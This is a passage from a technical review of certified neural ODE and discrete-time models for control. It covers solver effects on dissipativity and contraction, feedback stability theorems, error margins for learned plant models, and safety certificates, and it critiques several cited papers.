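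Each training step requires computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with Lq rows, which takes on the order of (Lq)³ operations. Luong and Moon estimate the corresponding number for a neural ODE as N(Lq)², where N is the number of times the solver evaluates the network. By these rough estimates, the discrete-time model needs less computation when its number of units, Lq, is smaller than N. Their test networks had 64 units, and they estimate that N is in the hundreds or thousands.

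In the earlier comparison, the constraint helped with 100 noisy samples and hurt with 200 clean ones. The results for 100 clean samples and 200 noisy ones suggest that the amount of data mattered more than the noise.

| System | 100 samples, no noise: plain | 100 samples, no noise: dissipative | 200 samples, noisy: plain | 200 samples, noisy: dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, spring and damper | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
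| Two-joint arm | 0.232 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Three-joint arm | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

With 100 samples, the constraint helped on every system even without noise. With 200 samples, it made the predictions for both arms slightly worse despite the noise. The dissipative network's error on the two-joint arm hardly depended on noise at either sample size, which suggests the restrictions on the weights limited its accuracy.

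Networks with two layers gave a lower error than those with one, three or four on all three systems. Adding identity connections between layers, so that each layer learns a correction to the previous layer's output, reduced the error on the mass-spring-damper system from 0.050 to 0.031. Luong and Moon label these comparisons as using 100 samples, but the baseline figures are identical to those for 200 clean samples.

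The discrete-time network had a similar speed advantage over Okamoto and Kojima's dissipative neural ODE on the arms, training in 7 and 9 minutes rather than 4.2 and 7.2 hours, and it was also more accurate. Most of the time difference probably comes from the differential equation solver, because the projection alone less than tripled Okamoto and Kojima's training time.

All three plants are linear, so a quadratic storage function describes them exactly. The tests therefore do not show how conservative the construction is for a nonlinear plant, such as a real arm, whose inertia changes with its position.

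Luong and Moon's numerical check of dissipativity is also narrow. Incremental dissipativity concerns any two trajectories, but they compare each time step of a simulation with the step before. This is the same as comparing a trajectory with a copy of itself delayed by one step, so the two always have almost the same state and input. The dissipative network's guarantee comes from the matrix inequality, and the check can only reveal errors in the implementation. For the plain network, they report a violation using the storage function of the real mass-spring-damper system. This does not prove that the plain network is not incrementally dissipative, because another storage function might still satisfy the dissipation inequality.

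## From the differential equation to the computed trajectory

A proof that V decreases along the exact solution of dx/dt = f(x, u) does not show that V decreases from one computed state to the next.

### Three guarantees that explicit Euler breaks

Explicit Euler computes the next state as x + h f(x, u), where h is the step size. For the strongly stable equation dx/dt = −50x, each step multiplies x by 1 − 50h, which has an absolute value above 1 when h exceeds 0.04. With h = 0.05 the factor is −1.5, so after one second the computed state is about 3,300 times its starting value, while the exact solution has practically vanished.

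For an undamped oscillator, dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −q, the exact amplitude is constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by √(1 + h²), so the computed amplitude grows at any step size h. Over 100 time units, it grows about 145-fold with h = 0.1 and by 65% with h = 0.01.

The third example is the integrator dx/dt = u with output y = x, which is passive with V = x²/2. An Euler step changes the stored energy by

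V(x + hu) − V(x) = h uy + h²u²/2

The energy supplied is h uy, so the model's stored energy rises by h²u²/2 more than the supply at every step. If the input alternates between 1 and −1, the state alternates between 0 and h, and the model gives out h² of energy every two steps, indefinitely. No other storage function can make the model passive. The computed states are exact if the input is constant during each step. The error comes from pairing that input with the output at the start of the step, so sampling alone can destroy passivity.

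In the published experiments with the dissipative projection, Okamoto and Kojima used explicit Euler for simplicity. They sampled outputs every 0.1 time units for the mass, spring and damper, every 0.01 for the pendulums and every 1/640 for the fluid. If V = |x|²/2 and F is the model's velocity, an Euler step of length h changes V by h∇V'F + h²|F|²/2, and the projection controls only the first term. For example, if the solver takes one step per sample and the mass starts at rest at q = 1 with no external force, the supply is zero but V rises from 0.5 to 0.505. The strict guarantee therefore holds for the differential equation, but not necessarily for the computed trajectory. Okamoto and Kojima also plotted stored and supplied energy for two trained models. The dissipation inequality held in those runs, but a few runs don't prove that it holds for every input.

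### Step sizes that preserve contraction

Suppose that f contracts at rate c, meaning that its one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most −c, and that its ordinary Lipschitz constant is L. Let Δx be the distance vector between two runs and Δf the difference between their velocities. After one Euler step,

|Δx + hΔf|² = |Δx|² + 2hΔx'Δf + h²|Δf|² ≤ (1 − 2hc + h²L²)|Δx|²

The runs therefore approach each other at every step if

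h < 2c/L²

The condition involves L as well as c because L limits how far a step can overshoot.

For dx/dt = −50x, c and L are both 50, so the limit on h is 0.04, which is exact. For the undamped oscillator, c is zero, so no step size satisfies the condition. For the mass-spring-damper system with m = k = 1 and damping b below 2, a suitable weighted norm gives c = b/2 and L = 1, so h must be below b. This limit is also exact, so a lightly damped machine needs small steps even when its motion is slow.

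The condition can also be far too strict. If one state decays at rate 1 and another at rate 50, the formula requires h below 0.0008, while the true limit is still 0.04.

*Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (Ballini, Gambarini and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition and applies it to a three-state linear system compressed to two states. The compressed model has an estimated one-sided constant of −3.14 and an estimated L of 10.4, which give a step limit of 0.058. (The printed formula omits the square on L, but the number includes it.) The limit for the original system is 0.12, so compression roughly halved the permitted step. Simulations at 99% of the limit settled near the correct equilibrium, although training covered only the first 0.5 time units. However, both constants were estimated from test data, and an L estimated from samples can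 be too small, so a proof needs an upper bound, such as one computed from the network's weights.

More accurate explicit solvers reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, raises the step-size limit for decay at rate 50 only from 0.04 to 0.056. With h = 0.1, it changes the undamped oscillator's amplitude by 0.0007% in 1,000 steps, which is accurate enough for most simulations.

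### Implicit Euler

Implicit Euler evaluates the velocity at the end of the step, so the new state x₊ appears on both sides:

x₊ = x + h f(x₊, u)

For two runs under the same input, this gives Δx = Δx₊ − hΔf₊. Multiplying by Δx₊' and using contraction,

Δx₊'Δx = |Δx₊|² − hΔx₊'Δf₊ ≥ (1 + hc)|Δx₊|²

The left side is at most |Δx₊||Δx|, so |Δx₊| ≤ |Δx|/(1 + hc). The distance shrinks for every positive h, and the bound does not depend on L.

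Implicit Euler also preserves dissipativity whenever the storage function is convex. A convex V lies above its tangent plane at x₊, and therefore

V(x₊) − V(x) ≤ ∇V(x₊)'(x₊ − x) = h∇V(x₊)'f(x₊, u) ≤ h w(u, y₊)

where y₊ is the output at the end of the step. The convex energy functions of Manek and Kolter and of Roth and colleagues meet this requirement, as long as the implicit equation has a solution.

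The disadvantage of implicit Euler is artificial damping. With h = 0.1, it shrinks the undamped oscillator's amplitude by a factor of 145 in 1,000 steps. It can also make an unstable model look stable. For dx/dt = 5x and h = 1, each step multiplies the state by −1/4, so the computed trajectory converges to zero while the exact solution grows exponentially.

### Solvers that keep the energy balance

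Implicit midpoint evaluates the velocity halfway between the old and new states, at x̄ = (x + x₊)/2:

x₊ = x + h f(x̄, u)

For a quadratic storage function V = x'Px, the change over a step is

V(x₊) − V(x) = 2(x₊ − x)'Px̄ = h∇V(x̄)'f(x̄, u) ≤ h w(u, ȳ)

where ȳ is the output at the midpoint. The first equality is exact, so the solver neither adds nor removes energy. Applied to Δx'PΔx, the same argument shows that distances between runs shrink at any step size. Implicit midpoint therefore suits NodeREN, whose guarantees rest on quadratic storage.

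The table compares the solvers on the three examples. For the integrator, it pairs the input with the output at the start, end or midpoint of the step, depending on the solver.

| Solver | Decay at rate 50, h = 0.05: factor per step | Undamped oscillator, h = 0.1: amplitude after 1,000 steps | Integrator: energy gained beyond supply, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | −1.5 | 145 | h²u²/2 |
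| Implicit Euler | 0.29 | 0.0069 | −h²u²/2 |
| Implicit midpoint | −0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact solution | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |

A method can conserve or dissipate energy as it should and still compute an inaccurate trajectory. With the midpoint rule, the computed oscillator lags the exact one by about 5 degrees after 1,000 steps. For decay at rate 50 with h = 1, the rule multiplies the state by −0.92 at each step, so the state alternates in sign and decays far too slowly.

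For other energy functions, the midpoint identity fails. If H = x⁴/4 and a step goes from 1 to 2, H rises by 3.75, but the gradient at the midpoint times the step length is only 3.375. Discrete-gradient methods replace ∇H by a vector g(x, x₊) that satisfies

g'(x₊ − x) = H(x₊) − H(x)

and equals ∇H when the two states coincide. For a port-Hamiltonian model, the step becomes x₊ = x + h[(J − R)g + Gu], with output y = G'g. Multiplying by g' gives

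H(x₊) − H(x) = −h g'Rg + h y'u ≤ h u'y

which is passivity for the computed states, whatever the shape of H. One choice of g is the average of ∇H along the straight line from x to x₊. When H is a neural network, this average generally needs numerical integration, which makes the balance approximate again. Another choice corrects the midpoint gradient:

g = ∇H(x̄) + (x₊ − x) [H(x₊) − H(x) − ∇H(x̄)'(x₊ − x)] / |x₊ − x|²

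This needs only H and its gradient, though near an equilibrium the program divides one tiny number by another and rounding errors matter.

### The cost of an implicit step

An explicit Euler step needs one evaluation of f, while an implicit step requires solving n nonlinear equations for the n states. Repeatedly substituting the latest guess for x₊ into the formula takes little computation, but for implicit midpoint it is guaranteed to converge only if h is below 2/L. For decay at rate 50, this means h must again be below 0.04. Newton's method allows larger steps, but each iteration needs the n × n Jacobian of f and a linear solve, which takes on the order of n³ operations.

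During training, the program must also differentiate through the solution. It does not need to store the iterations, because it can compute the sensitivity of x₊ by differentiating the implicit equation and solving one more linear system per step.

The number of iterations needed varies from step to step, but a real-time controller has a fixed deadline, so the solver may have to stop early. Stopping early leaves a residual r in the equation, which makes the implicit midpoint energy balance wrong by ∇V(x̄)'r. Dissipation can offset a small error of this kind if the model loses energy at every state, but not if the model is on the boundary of passivity.

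### How the training solver changes the learned model

The solver also affects what a model learns, because training adjusts the weights until the computed trajectory, which includes the solver's error, fits the data. In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) sampled the exact solution of the undamped oscillator every 0.1 time units and trained a linear model dx/dt = θx on the samples. With Euler steps, the error was very low at h = 0.1 but rose sharply at smaller steps, even though smaller steps should make a solver more accurate.

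A perfect fit requires I + hθ to equal the plant's true one-step map, which gives the learned matrix θ the eigenvalues −0.05 ± 0.998i. This artificial damping exactly cancels Euler's artificial growth, so at h = 0.1 the computed amplitude stays constant, as in the data. The exact solution of the learned equation, however, shrinks to 0.7% of its starting amplitude in 100 time units. A certificate for this θ would correctly prove that the model contracts at rate 0.05, although the plant does not contract. Fitting with RK4 leaves an error of the opposite sign, a growth rate of about 0.00000007, which is negligible in practice but formally makes the model unstable.

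Numerical analysts describe such effects with a modified differential equation whose exact solution passes through the computed states. *Neural network-enhanced integrators for simulating ordinary differential equations* (2025) proves that such an equation exists for solvers with a built-in neural correction, and notes that the approach matters most for qualitative behaviour over very long times. Training through a solver fits the modified equation to the plant, but the proofs in the earlier sections apply to the unmodified equation.

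*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (Farenga and Manzoni, 2026) shows that the training solver confines the eigenvalues of the learned Jacobian to the solver's stability region, the set of rates at which the numerical solution does not grow. For example, if the true system decays at rate 50 and the data arrive every 0.1 time units, a model trained with one Euler step per sample learns a rate of 9.9. The model reproduces the samples perfectly, but a more accurate solver would reveal that it decays at the wrong rate between them.

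Ordinary testing misses this because it usually uses the same solver as training. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) found no clear link between step size and accuracy when they trained and tested with the same solver, on image classification and two synthetic tasks. When they switched to a more accurate solver to test models trained with large steps, accuracy dropped sharply. For models trained below a critical step size, which differed between datasets, accuracy no longer depended on the test solver. Their training algorithm therefore compares the current solver with a more accurate one every 50 training iterations and reduces the step size if accuracy falls with the latter.

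Krishnapriyan and colleagues use a similar check after training. They shrink the step size h and require the error to level off near its value at the step size used in training. Models trained with RK4 passed on the oscillator and four other systems, including a pendulum and a fluid flow, while Euler-trained models failed on all five. Passing shows that the model represents a differential equation, which may not be the plant's. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that models trained with midpoint or RK4 steps could be run with other solvers, while Euler-trained models could not.

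Another remedy is to fit velocities instead of trajectories. On an epidemic model, Ballini and colleagues compared a network trained through Euler steps with one trained on velocities from the known equations. The Euler-trained network was most accurate near its training step size and got worse at smaller ones. The velocity-trained network was less accurate at that step size but kept improving as the step size shrank.

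Farenga and Manzoni instead estimate the velocities from recordings. Their method joins successive recorded states by straight lines, picks random points on each line and trains the model to output the line's slope there. The resulting models were more than ten times as accurate as those from trajectory training with the same number of iterations, and they worked with other solvers and step sizes. For the oscillator sampled every 0.1 time units, this method gives an undamped model whose frequency is correct to within one part in a million.

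However, straight lines cannot recover what happened between widely spaced samples. When the true decay rate is 50, the same loss gives an estimate of 14.9. Computing slopes also amplifies noise, so a standard deviation of 0.005 in the states becomes 0.7 in the slopes when samples are 0.01 apart.

### Proving in discrete or continuous time

A designer can avoid the solver by proving the property for the map from one sample to the next, as in RENs, ECO and the dissipative network of Luong and Moon. The proof then applies directly to the computed states, apart from rounding, and each step takes a predictable amount of computation. This is usually the simpler choice if the recordings and the controller share one fixed sampling rate.

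The model is then tied to that sampling rate. To run it at half the rate, the program can apply the map twice per step. Doubling the rate requires a map that gives the original when applied twice, and such a map may not exist. For example, the contracting model x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) has no such one-state linear map, because no real number squares to −0.5. Irregularly sampled recordings must be resampled, or the network must take the sampling interval as an extra input and the proof must hold for every interval.

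A continuous-time model needs no fixed time grid, as *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) notes. With a quadratic storage function and the implicit midpoint rule, the dissipativity guarantee also holds for irregular time steps, because the energy inequality holds for each step separately and the inequalities can be summed.

Adaptive solvers are less suitable for a proof. They choose the step size h to keep an estimated error below a tolerance, which does not ensure that the energy inequality holds. They may also choose different step sizes for two runs, but the contraction argument assumes the same step sizes for both.

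If implicit steps are too slow, the designer can divide each sampling interval into explicit Euler steps of length h < 2c/L². The mass, spring and damper with b = 0.1 and one sample per time unit needs at least eleven such steps per sample. Steps this short preserve contraction, but the designer must check passivity separately, as the integrator example shows.

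## What a certified model proves about the controlled system

The certificates in the previous sections apply to the model, but the controller acts on the plant. Feedback theorems can show that the model and the controller together form a stable system. That proof can extend to the plant and the controller only if there is a known bound on the model's error.

### The small-gain and passivity theorems

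Suppose that a system turns the input u into the output y, and that a controller turns y into a signal z. The loop applies u = d − z, where d is a disturbance or a command. Let γ be the L2 gain of the system and K that of the controller. If both start from rest and the loop has a solution, the norms satisfy

‖u‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + K‖y‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + Kγ‖u‖

If Kγ < 1, the small-gain theorem gives ‖u‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(1 − Kγ). A signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so a finite disturbance has a finite effect. Other initial states only add constants to the bound.

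The passivity theorem uses energy instead. Let the system be passive with storage function V₁, so that dV₁/dt ≤ u'y. Let the controller be strictly passive, with storage V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ y'z − ε y'y for some positive ε. Adding the two inequalities and substituting u = d − z gives

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ d'y − ε y'y

The energy that the controller takes out of the system cancels, and the gain from d to y is at most 1/ε. If the controller also has a finite gain, z and u stay finite too. The theorem does not guarantee convergence to one state. For example, a damper brings a free mass to rest, but the mass can stop anywhere.

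The system dx/dt = −x + 2u with y = x is passive and has a gain of 2, so the passivity and small-gain theorems both apply to it. With the feedback u = −Ky it becomes dx/dt = −(1 + 2K)x, which is stable for every positive K, as the passivity theorem shows. The small-gain theorem proves stability only for K < 0.5, because its condition does not depend on the sign of the feedback. For u = +Ky, the limit of 0.5 is exact.

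The stored energies of many connected systems also add up, and Sivaranjani and colleagues note that control designs for large networks widely use this property. If the controller is a neural network, its gain alone may describe it too crudely. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes each activation by a slope-type constraint, similar to those used earlier for Lipschitz bounds, and looks for a Lyapunov certificate for the closed loop after the controller is trained.

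### When the plant replaces the model

Suppose the model has a gain of 2 and the plant's output differs from the model's by at most 0.3‖u‖ for every input u. The small-gain theorem, applied to the model alone, certifies every controller with a gain below 1/2. The plant's gain may be as high as 2.3, so certifying a controller for the plant this way requires a controller gain below 1/2.3, or about 0.435.

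A controller with a gain of 0.47 passes the test for the model, since 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, but fails it for the plant, since 2.3 × 0.47 = 1.08. A loop that fails the test can be unstable. For example, let the model be dx/dt = −x + 2u and the plant dx/dt = −x + 2.3u, both with y = x. With u = 0.47y, the model becomes dx/dt = −0.06x, which is stable, but the plant becomes dx/dt = 0.081x, and its state doubles about every 8.6 time units.

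An engineer can often prove more by using the whole model instead of just its gain. With the same model and u = −Ky, the model and controller form a loop, and the model's error acts on this loop from outside. The loop's transfer function from the error's output to its input is, up to sign, K(s + 1)/(s + 1 + 2K), which has gain K. The small-gain theorem then requires only 0.3K < 1, so it certifies any K up to 3.3 for every plant within the error bound.

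All of this depends on the error gain being at most 0.3 for every input. A recording can give only a lower bound on that gain, because the largest error may lie in a band of frequencies that the training input missed, like the one in the circuit example.

Passivity is harder to transfer from model to plant than a gain bound. If the model's error has a gain of 0.3, the supplied energy, the integral of u'y, differs between model and plant by at most 0.3 times the integral of u'u. The model therefore proves that the plant is passive only if it satisfies the stricter supply rate u'y − δu'u with δ of at least 0.3. The mass, spring and damper system does not satisfy this condition for any positive δ, so an accurate model of it could not prove that it is passive, however small the error bound, and the evidence has to come from physics.

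### Why learn a passive model of a passive plant?

If the plant is already known from physics to be passive, the passivity theorem applies to it directly, and any strictly passive controller with a finite gain stabilises it in the sense above. This guarantee needs no model, which raises the question of why one would learn a passive model.

One use of a model is to improve the controller's performance. For the mass, spring and damper with m = k = 1 and b = 0.1, the feedback u = −Kv keeps the system stable for every positive K, but the decay rate depends strongly on K. The motion decays at rate 0.1 with K = 0.1 and at rate 1 with K = 1.9. With K = 20 the rate is only 0.05, no faster than without a controller. Choosing K = 1.9 requires estimates of m, k and b. If the real mass is 20% heavier than the model's, the same controller still keeps the system stable, but the decay rate falls to 0.83.

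A passive model also keeps the design problem solvable. The identified circuit model became unstable when a capacitor replaced the voltage source, although the real circuit did not. A design program using this model would reject safe controllers or add feedback to correct an instability that the plant doesn't have. A model also predicts the plant's response to a planned input, which passivity alone cannot do.

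The model is passive because of its formula and would be passive even if the plant were not, so its passivity is not evidence about the plant.

The model-free guarantee applies only if the controller, sensors and motors also preserve passivity. Sampling can destroy passivity, as in the earlier integrator example. If a digital controller updates the force −Kv on a free unit mass every 0.1 time units, the loop is unstable for K above 20, although a continuous controller would be stable at any positive gain.

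### Margins that cover the model's error

For a Lyapunov certificate, the model's error enters through the gradient of V. Let f̂ be the model's vector field under the chosen feedback law and f the plant's, with |f − f̂| ≤ ε in the region of interest. If |∇V| ≤ M and the model satisfies dV/dt ≤ −β, then along the plant's trajectories

dV/dt ≤ −β + Mε

so V decreases for the plant as well if β > Mε. The same argument works for a storage function if the model satisfies dV/dt ≤ w(u, y) − β, apart from a further term for errors in the output.

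An early use of such a margin for a learned model and a learned controller is by Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*. One network learns the vector field from sampled states, inputs and velocities. The program then trains V and a controller on that model, and a satisfiability solver searches for counterexamples. To bound ε, they compare any pair of state and input with the nearest sample, at most a distance r away. The plant's velocity changes by at most L_f r between the two points and the model's by at most L_f̂ r, where L_f and L_f̂ are their Lipschitz constants. If the largest fitting error at the samples is a, then

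ε ≤ L_f r + a + L_f̂ r

If both Lipschitz constants are 5 and r = a = 0.01, the error is at most 0.11. For M = 2, the margin β must then exceed 0.22.

Zhou and colleagues compute L_f̂ with LipSDP and penalise |∇V| during training, which keeps the required margin small. They assume that L_f and the plant's linearisation at the equilibrium are known. No finite set of measurements can determine L_f, since the plant's dynamics could change abruptly between two sampled states. The formula also treats the sampled velocities as exact, so measurement noise would need another term.

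The number of measurements is a practical obstacle. With each state and input ranging from −1 to 1, keeping r at 0.01 on a regular grid takes about 5 million samples for two states and one input, and about 560 billion for four states and one input. Each sample is an experiment on the machine, whereas the grid points in the earlier discussion of verification only required evaluating a known function.

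As in the earlier sampling check, a constant margin cannot hold near the equilibrium. The paper states the condition for every nonzero state, but the solver checks it only outside a small ball. For the model dx/dt = −x with V = x², dV/dt = −2x², so a constant margin of 0.22 holds only where |x| is at least 0.33. Replacing the constant margin with the local error term, 2|x| × 0.11, lowers this threshold to 0.11.

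Zhou and colleagues tested the method numerically on the Van der Pol oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a unicycle that follows a path. They report regions of attraction comparable to those computed from the true equations and larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for a linear model. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) likewise identifies the plant from data collected in advance, then trains and verifies a neural controller together with its Lyapunov function.

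### Bounds that hold with high probability

Statistical methods give error bounds that hold with some probability instead of in the worst case. Gaussian process regression, for example, estimates the vector field with an error band that widens away from the data. Zhou and colleagues cite work that uses such bands to prove stability with high probability, but prefer worst-case bounds for safety-critical uses. Statistical methods still need a smoothness assumption, because the band is valid only if the plant is as smooth as the chosen statistical model assumes.

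Conformal prediction needs no assumption about smoothness. The engineer sets aside some recorded runs, calculates the model's largest error in each, and sorts these errors. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest value exceeds the largest error in a new run with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any model and any plant, provided the new run comes from the same conditions as the others. A probability of 99.9% requires at least 999 runs.

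The condition about the new run matters in control because a new controller takes the plant to different states from those in the recordings, so the old errors may no longer be representative. Recording new runs with that controller restores the guarantee, but the engineer must then run the controller before proving it safe. The result also applies to a run drawn at random, whereas a Lyapunov proof needs the error bound at every state in the region.

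### A certificate for a Koopman model and its plant

Xu and colleagues set out to transfer dissipativity itself from a model to a plant. With z for the state in the Koopman model's coordinates, the repair described earlier ensures that

V(next z) − V(z) ≤ w(u, y) − ρ|z|² − ν|u|²

The positive numbers ρ and ν provide the margin. A theorem gives their minimum values, which depend on the measurement noise, the spacing of the test data, the largest errors at those data and several Lipschitz constants. If ρ and ν reach these values, the theorem guarantees that the plant is dissipative outside a ball around the origin.

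The printed proof does not establish this. Its lower bound on w, ρ|z|² + ν|u|², is derived from the inequality but leaves out the change in stored energy, as does the 2023 definition of incremental dissipativity. The proof ends with the claim that the supply rate is never negative. It also has no term for the error in the predicted next state, although the plant's stored energy after one step depends on that error. The paper assumes from the start that the plant is dissipative with the same Q, S and R.

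The test case, a simulated Duffing oscillator with two states lifted to 50 coordinates, shows that these gaps matter. The output is

y = 0.2 sin(0.2q) + 0.8 cos(0.5v) + u

and the supply rate is uy − 0.01y². At q = 1, v = 0 and u = −0.4, the output is 0.44 and the supply rate is −0.18, so the proof's final claim is false there. The assumption about the plant fails too. With no input, the oscillator at rest has an output of 0.8, so the supply rate stays at −0.0064 while the state does not move, which no storage function allows.

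Without input, the certified model's stored energy decays to zero, so its output must tend to 0 instead of the plant's resting output of 0.8. Subtracting the resting output from the data before training would remove this mismatch.

Xu and colleagues trained on 320 simulated trajectories and kept 80 for validation, then measured the model's errors at 250,000 states on a grid. They compared the repaired model with the unrepaired one and with the true system, but did not run a controller. Even with a valid proof, the result would be limited because it excludes a ball of radius 1, and a successful controller would keep the oscillator inside that ball most of the time.

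### Deriving a controller from the supply rate

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, obtain the controller directly from a dissipativity certificate. Their supply rate is x'Qx + 2x'Su + u'Ru, with the state in place of the output and matrices that may depend on x. If R is positive definite, completing the square gives

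w = (u + R⁻¹S'x)'R(u + R⁻¹S'x) − x'(SR⁻¹S' − Q)x

The feedback law u = −R⁻¹S'x makes the squared term zero. If SR⁻¹S' − Q is positive definite, then w is negative at every nonzero state, and the storage function becomes a Lyapunov function for the closed loop.

The controller stabilises any plant that satisfies the same dissipation inequality, so the certificate can cover a range of plants. For the unstable plants dx/dt = ax + u, take V = x²/2, Q = 3.5, S = 2 and R = 1. The inequality holds for every a up to 1.25, and the controller is u = −2x. If the model has a = 1, the guarantee therefore still holds when the plant's true a is up to 0.25 higher. The closed loop is stable for every a below 2, so the certificate is conservative.

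Wang and colleagues train V, Q, S and R with penalties and counterexamples and check the result with dReal. They use the plants' true equations, so their experiments do not test the effect of errors in a learned model. All the tests are simulations of systems with two to four states. The table gives the accumulated cost |x|² + |u|², averaged over 30 random starting states. The trajectory-trained controller, which they call a neural ODE controller, minimises the cost of simulated runs and has no certificate.

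| Controller | Circuit, 2 states | Pendulum, 2 states | Pendulum with controller memory, 3 states | Flexible rod on a cart, 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a Lyapunov function | – | 119.7 | 125.7 | 3,191.2 |
| Dissipativity | 34.4 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 412.9 |
| Dissipativity, trained towards the stated cost | 19.5 | 37.8 | 15.1 | 361.3 |
| Trained on trajectories, no certificate | 15.0 | 38.8 | 13.7 | 284.0 |

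On the linear circuit, the dissipativity controller matched the cost of LQR, which is optimal for such a plant. The trajectory-trained controller had a lower cost there only because the test covered a finite time. It did not stabilise the circuit, so its cost would continue to accumulate. On the rod, the certified controller had a 27% higher cost than the uncertified one, and its certificate covers only states within 0.1 of the equilibrium in each coordinate.

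### Steering between several equilibria

The model of Griss Salas and King, dx/dt = −r(x)(x − g(x, u)), has its equilibria where x = g(x, u). To bring the plant to a target x*, their controller adjusts the input continuously:

du/dt = −η ∇ᵤ ½|g(x, u) − x*|²

where η sets the speed of adjustment. They tested it on four simulated plants with one or two states and added noise to the states. Each test had 100 trials with ten random targets per trial. The table gives the share of targets that the controller reached to within 2% of the plant's typical range.

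| Plant | States | Within 2% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Two connected water tanks | 2 | 78% and 70% |
| Bistable system dx/dt = u + x − x³ | 1 | 100% |
| Budworm population | 1 | 77% |
| Genetic switch | 2 | 85% and 91% |

The experiments did not include a rival controller on the same tasks, so the percentages don't show whether a simpler method would do as well. The theory covers the equilibria of one-state systems under a constant input, and a linear version of the rule for u, but not the closed loop, in which x and u change together.

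In the bistable system, the plant's slope at the unstable target x* = 0.2 is 1 − 3(0.2)² = 0.88. If the model is exact, linearising the equations for x and u shows that the loop is stable only if η > 0.88r², where r is the value of r(x) at the target. Stability requires η above 0.88 when r = 1 and above about 14 when r = 4. Training can find many pairs of r and g that give the same vector field, so two models with identical predictions can differ in whether the loop is stable at the same η. Griss Salas and King likewise observed that the controller failed at this target when η was too small.

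### A trial on a steel-processing machine

None of the experiments above involved hardware. Koch, King and colleagues did use a real machine, though without a stability certificate. In *First Contact* (2025), they control friction-stir processing, in which a rotating tool heats and deforms metal. Their neural ODE has one state, the tool temperature T:

dT/dt = (e(T, P)P − h(T − T₀))/C

Here P is the machine's power, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, and h and C are trained constants. A network with 15 hidden units computes e, the fraction of the power that becomes heat. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, so if h and C are positive, the model's temperature stays bounded whenever the power is bounded.

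The researchers trained the model on seven runs with stainless steel and used it to choose a power profile for each of two target temperatures, 750 and 775°C. They then added these two runs to the data, retrained the model and ran four more profiles. In all six runs the maximum temperature was 3 to 8°C above the target, an error of about 1% or less.

That figure is a poor measure of the model, because the machine switches to its own temperature control when the tool reaches the target. The error during heating is more informative, and there the mean difference between predicted and measured temperatures ranged from 7% to 20.5%, mostly because of a timing mismatch soon after the tool touched the metal. The profiles were also open-loop, meaning they did not react to the measured temperature. The trial shows that a small neural ODE can be used to plan a useful input for a plant that is already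 stable. It does not test a certified feedback controller, and Koch and colleagues leave feedback to future work.

### Stable trajectories can be unsafe

Even a valid stability proof for the plant may not be enough. Stability concerns where trajectories end up, whereas safety means that they never enter a forbidden region on the way. In the earlier example of temporary growth,

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

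the trajectory from (0, 1) converges to the origin, but x₁ first rises to 3.7. If a wall stands at x₁ = 2, the system hits it.

To prove safety, one finds a forward invariant set, which trajectories cannot leave, that contains no forbidden states. The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function are an obvious choice. Here V = x₁² + 100x₂² is a Lyapunov function, and the set V ≤ 4 does not reach the wall. At x₁ = 0, this set proves safety for starting values of x₂ up to 0.2, but values up to 0.54 are actually safe.

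A barrier function h describes the safe set directly. It is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, and it must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive α. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h may rise and fall freely inside the set, and the state need not converge anywhere.

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, certify an invariant set for a simulated segway with three states. They combine its known equations with a neural controller and treat the result as a neural ODE. The set is V ≤ 0.15, where V is a learned quadratic function. A trajectory can leave the set only through its boundary, so they need to check that dV/dt < 0 only there. They cover the boundary with small boxes and bound dV/dt in each. For a robust certificate, they repeat the check for all values of the 11 physical parameters within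 2% of their nominal values.

The table shows how many of 1,000 trajectories stayed in the set. An optimiser chose the starting states to make the controllers fail, and in the last test it also chose the parameters. Robust LQR and robust MBP are earlier methods for designing controllers that tolerate errors in the model.

| Controller | Nominal parameters | Parameters up to 2% off | Certificate |
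|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LQR | 96.2% | 92.8% | none |
| Robust MBP | 94.3% | 93.6% | none |
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2% | 52.6% | none |
| With samples concentrated on the boundary | 100% | 68.9% | nominal parameters |
| With worst-case states and parameters in training | 100% | 97.8% | nominal parameters |
| With both | 100% | 100% | all parameters within 2% |

The controller in the fourth row has a valid proof for the nominal equations, yet nearly a third of the trajectories left the set when the parameters were at most 2% off. Certification took 3.1 seconds for the nominal parameters and 55 minutes for the whole parameter range. This robust certificate still holds only if the equations have the right form, so it does not cover effects they omit, such as a delay in the motor.

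*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) adds a barrier-type safety condition to a neural ODE that has a convex Lyapunov function for stability. At each state, an optimization program makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that satisfies both conditions. The barrier function is a network fitted to the smallest safety margin along simulated trajectories, so an error in the fit can make the safety condition wrong.

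The two conditions can also conflict. In a plane with a round obstacle, no smooth vector field can bring every state outside the obstacle to one target while keeping all trajectories out of the obstacle. Some trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right. States on the line between these two groups, behind the obstacle, can go neither way, so the safe set must exclude them.

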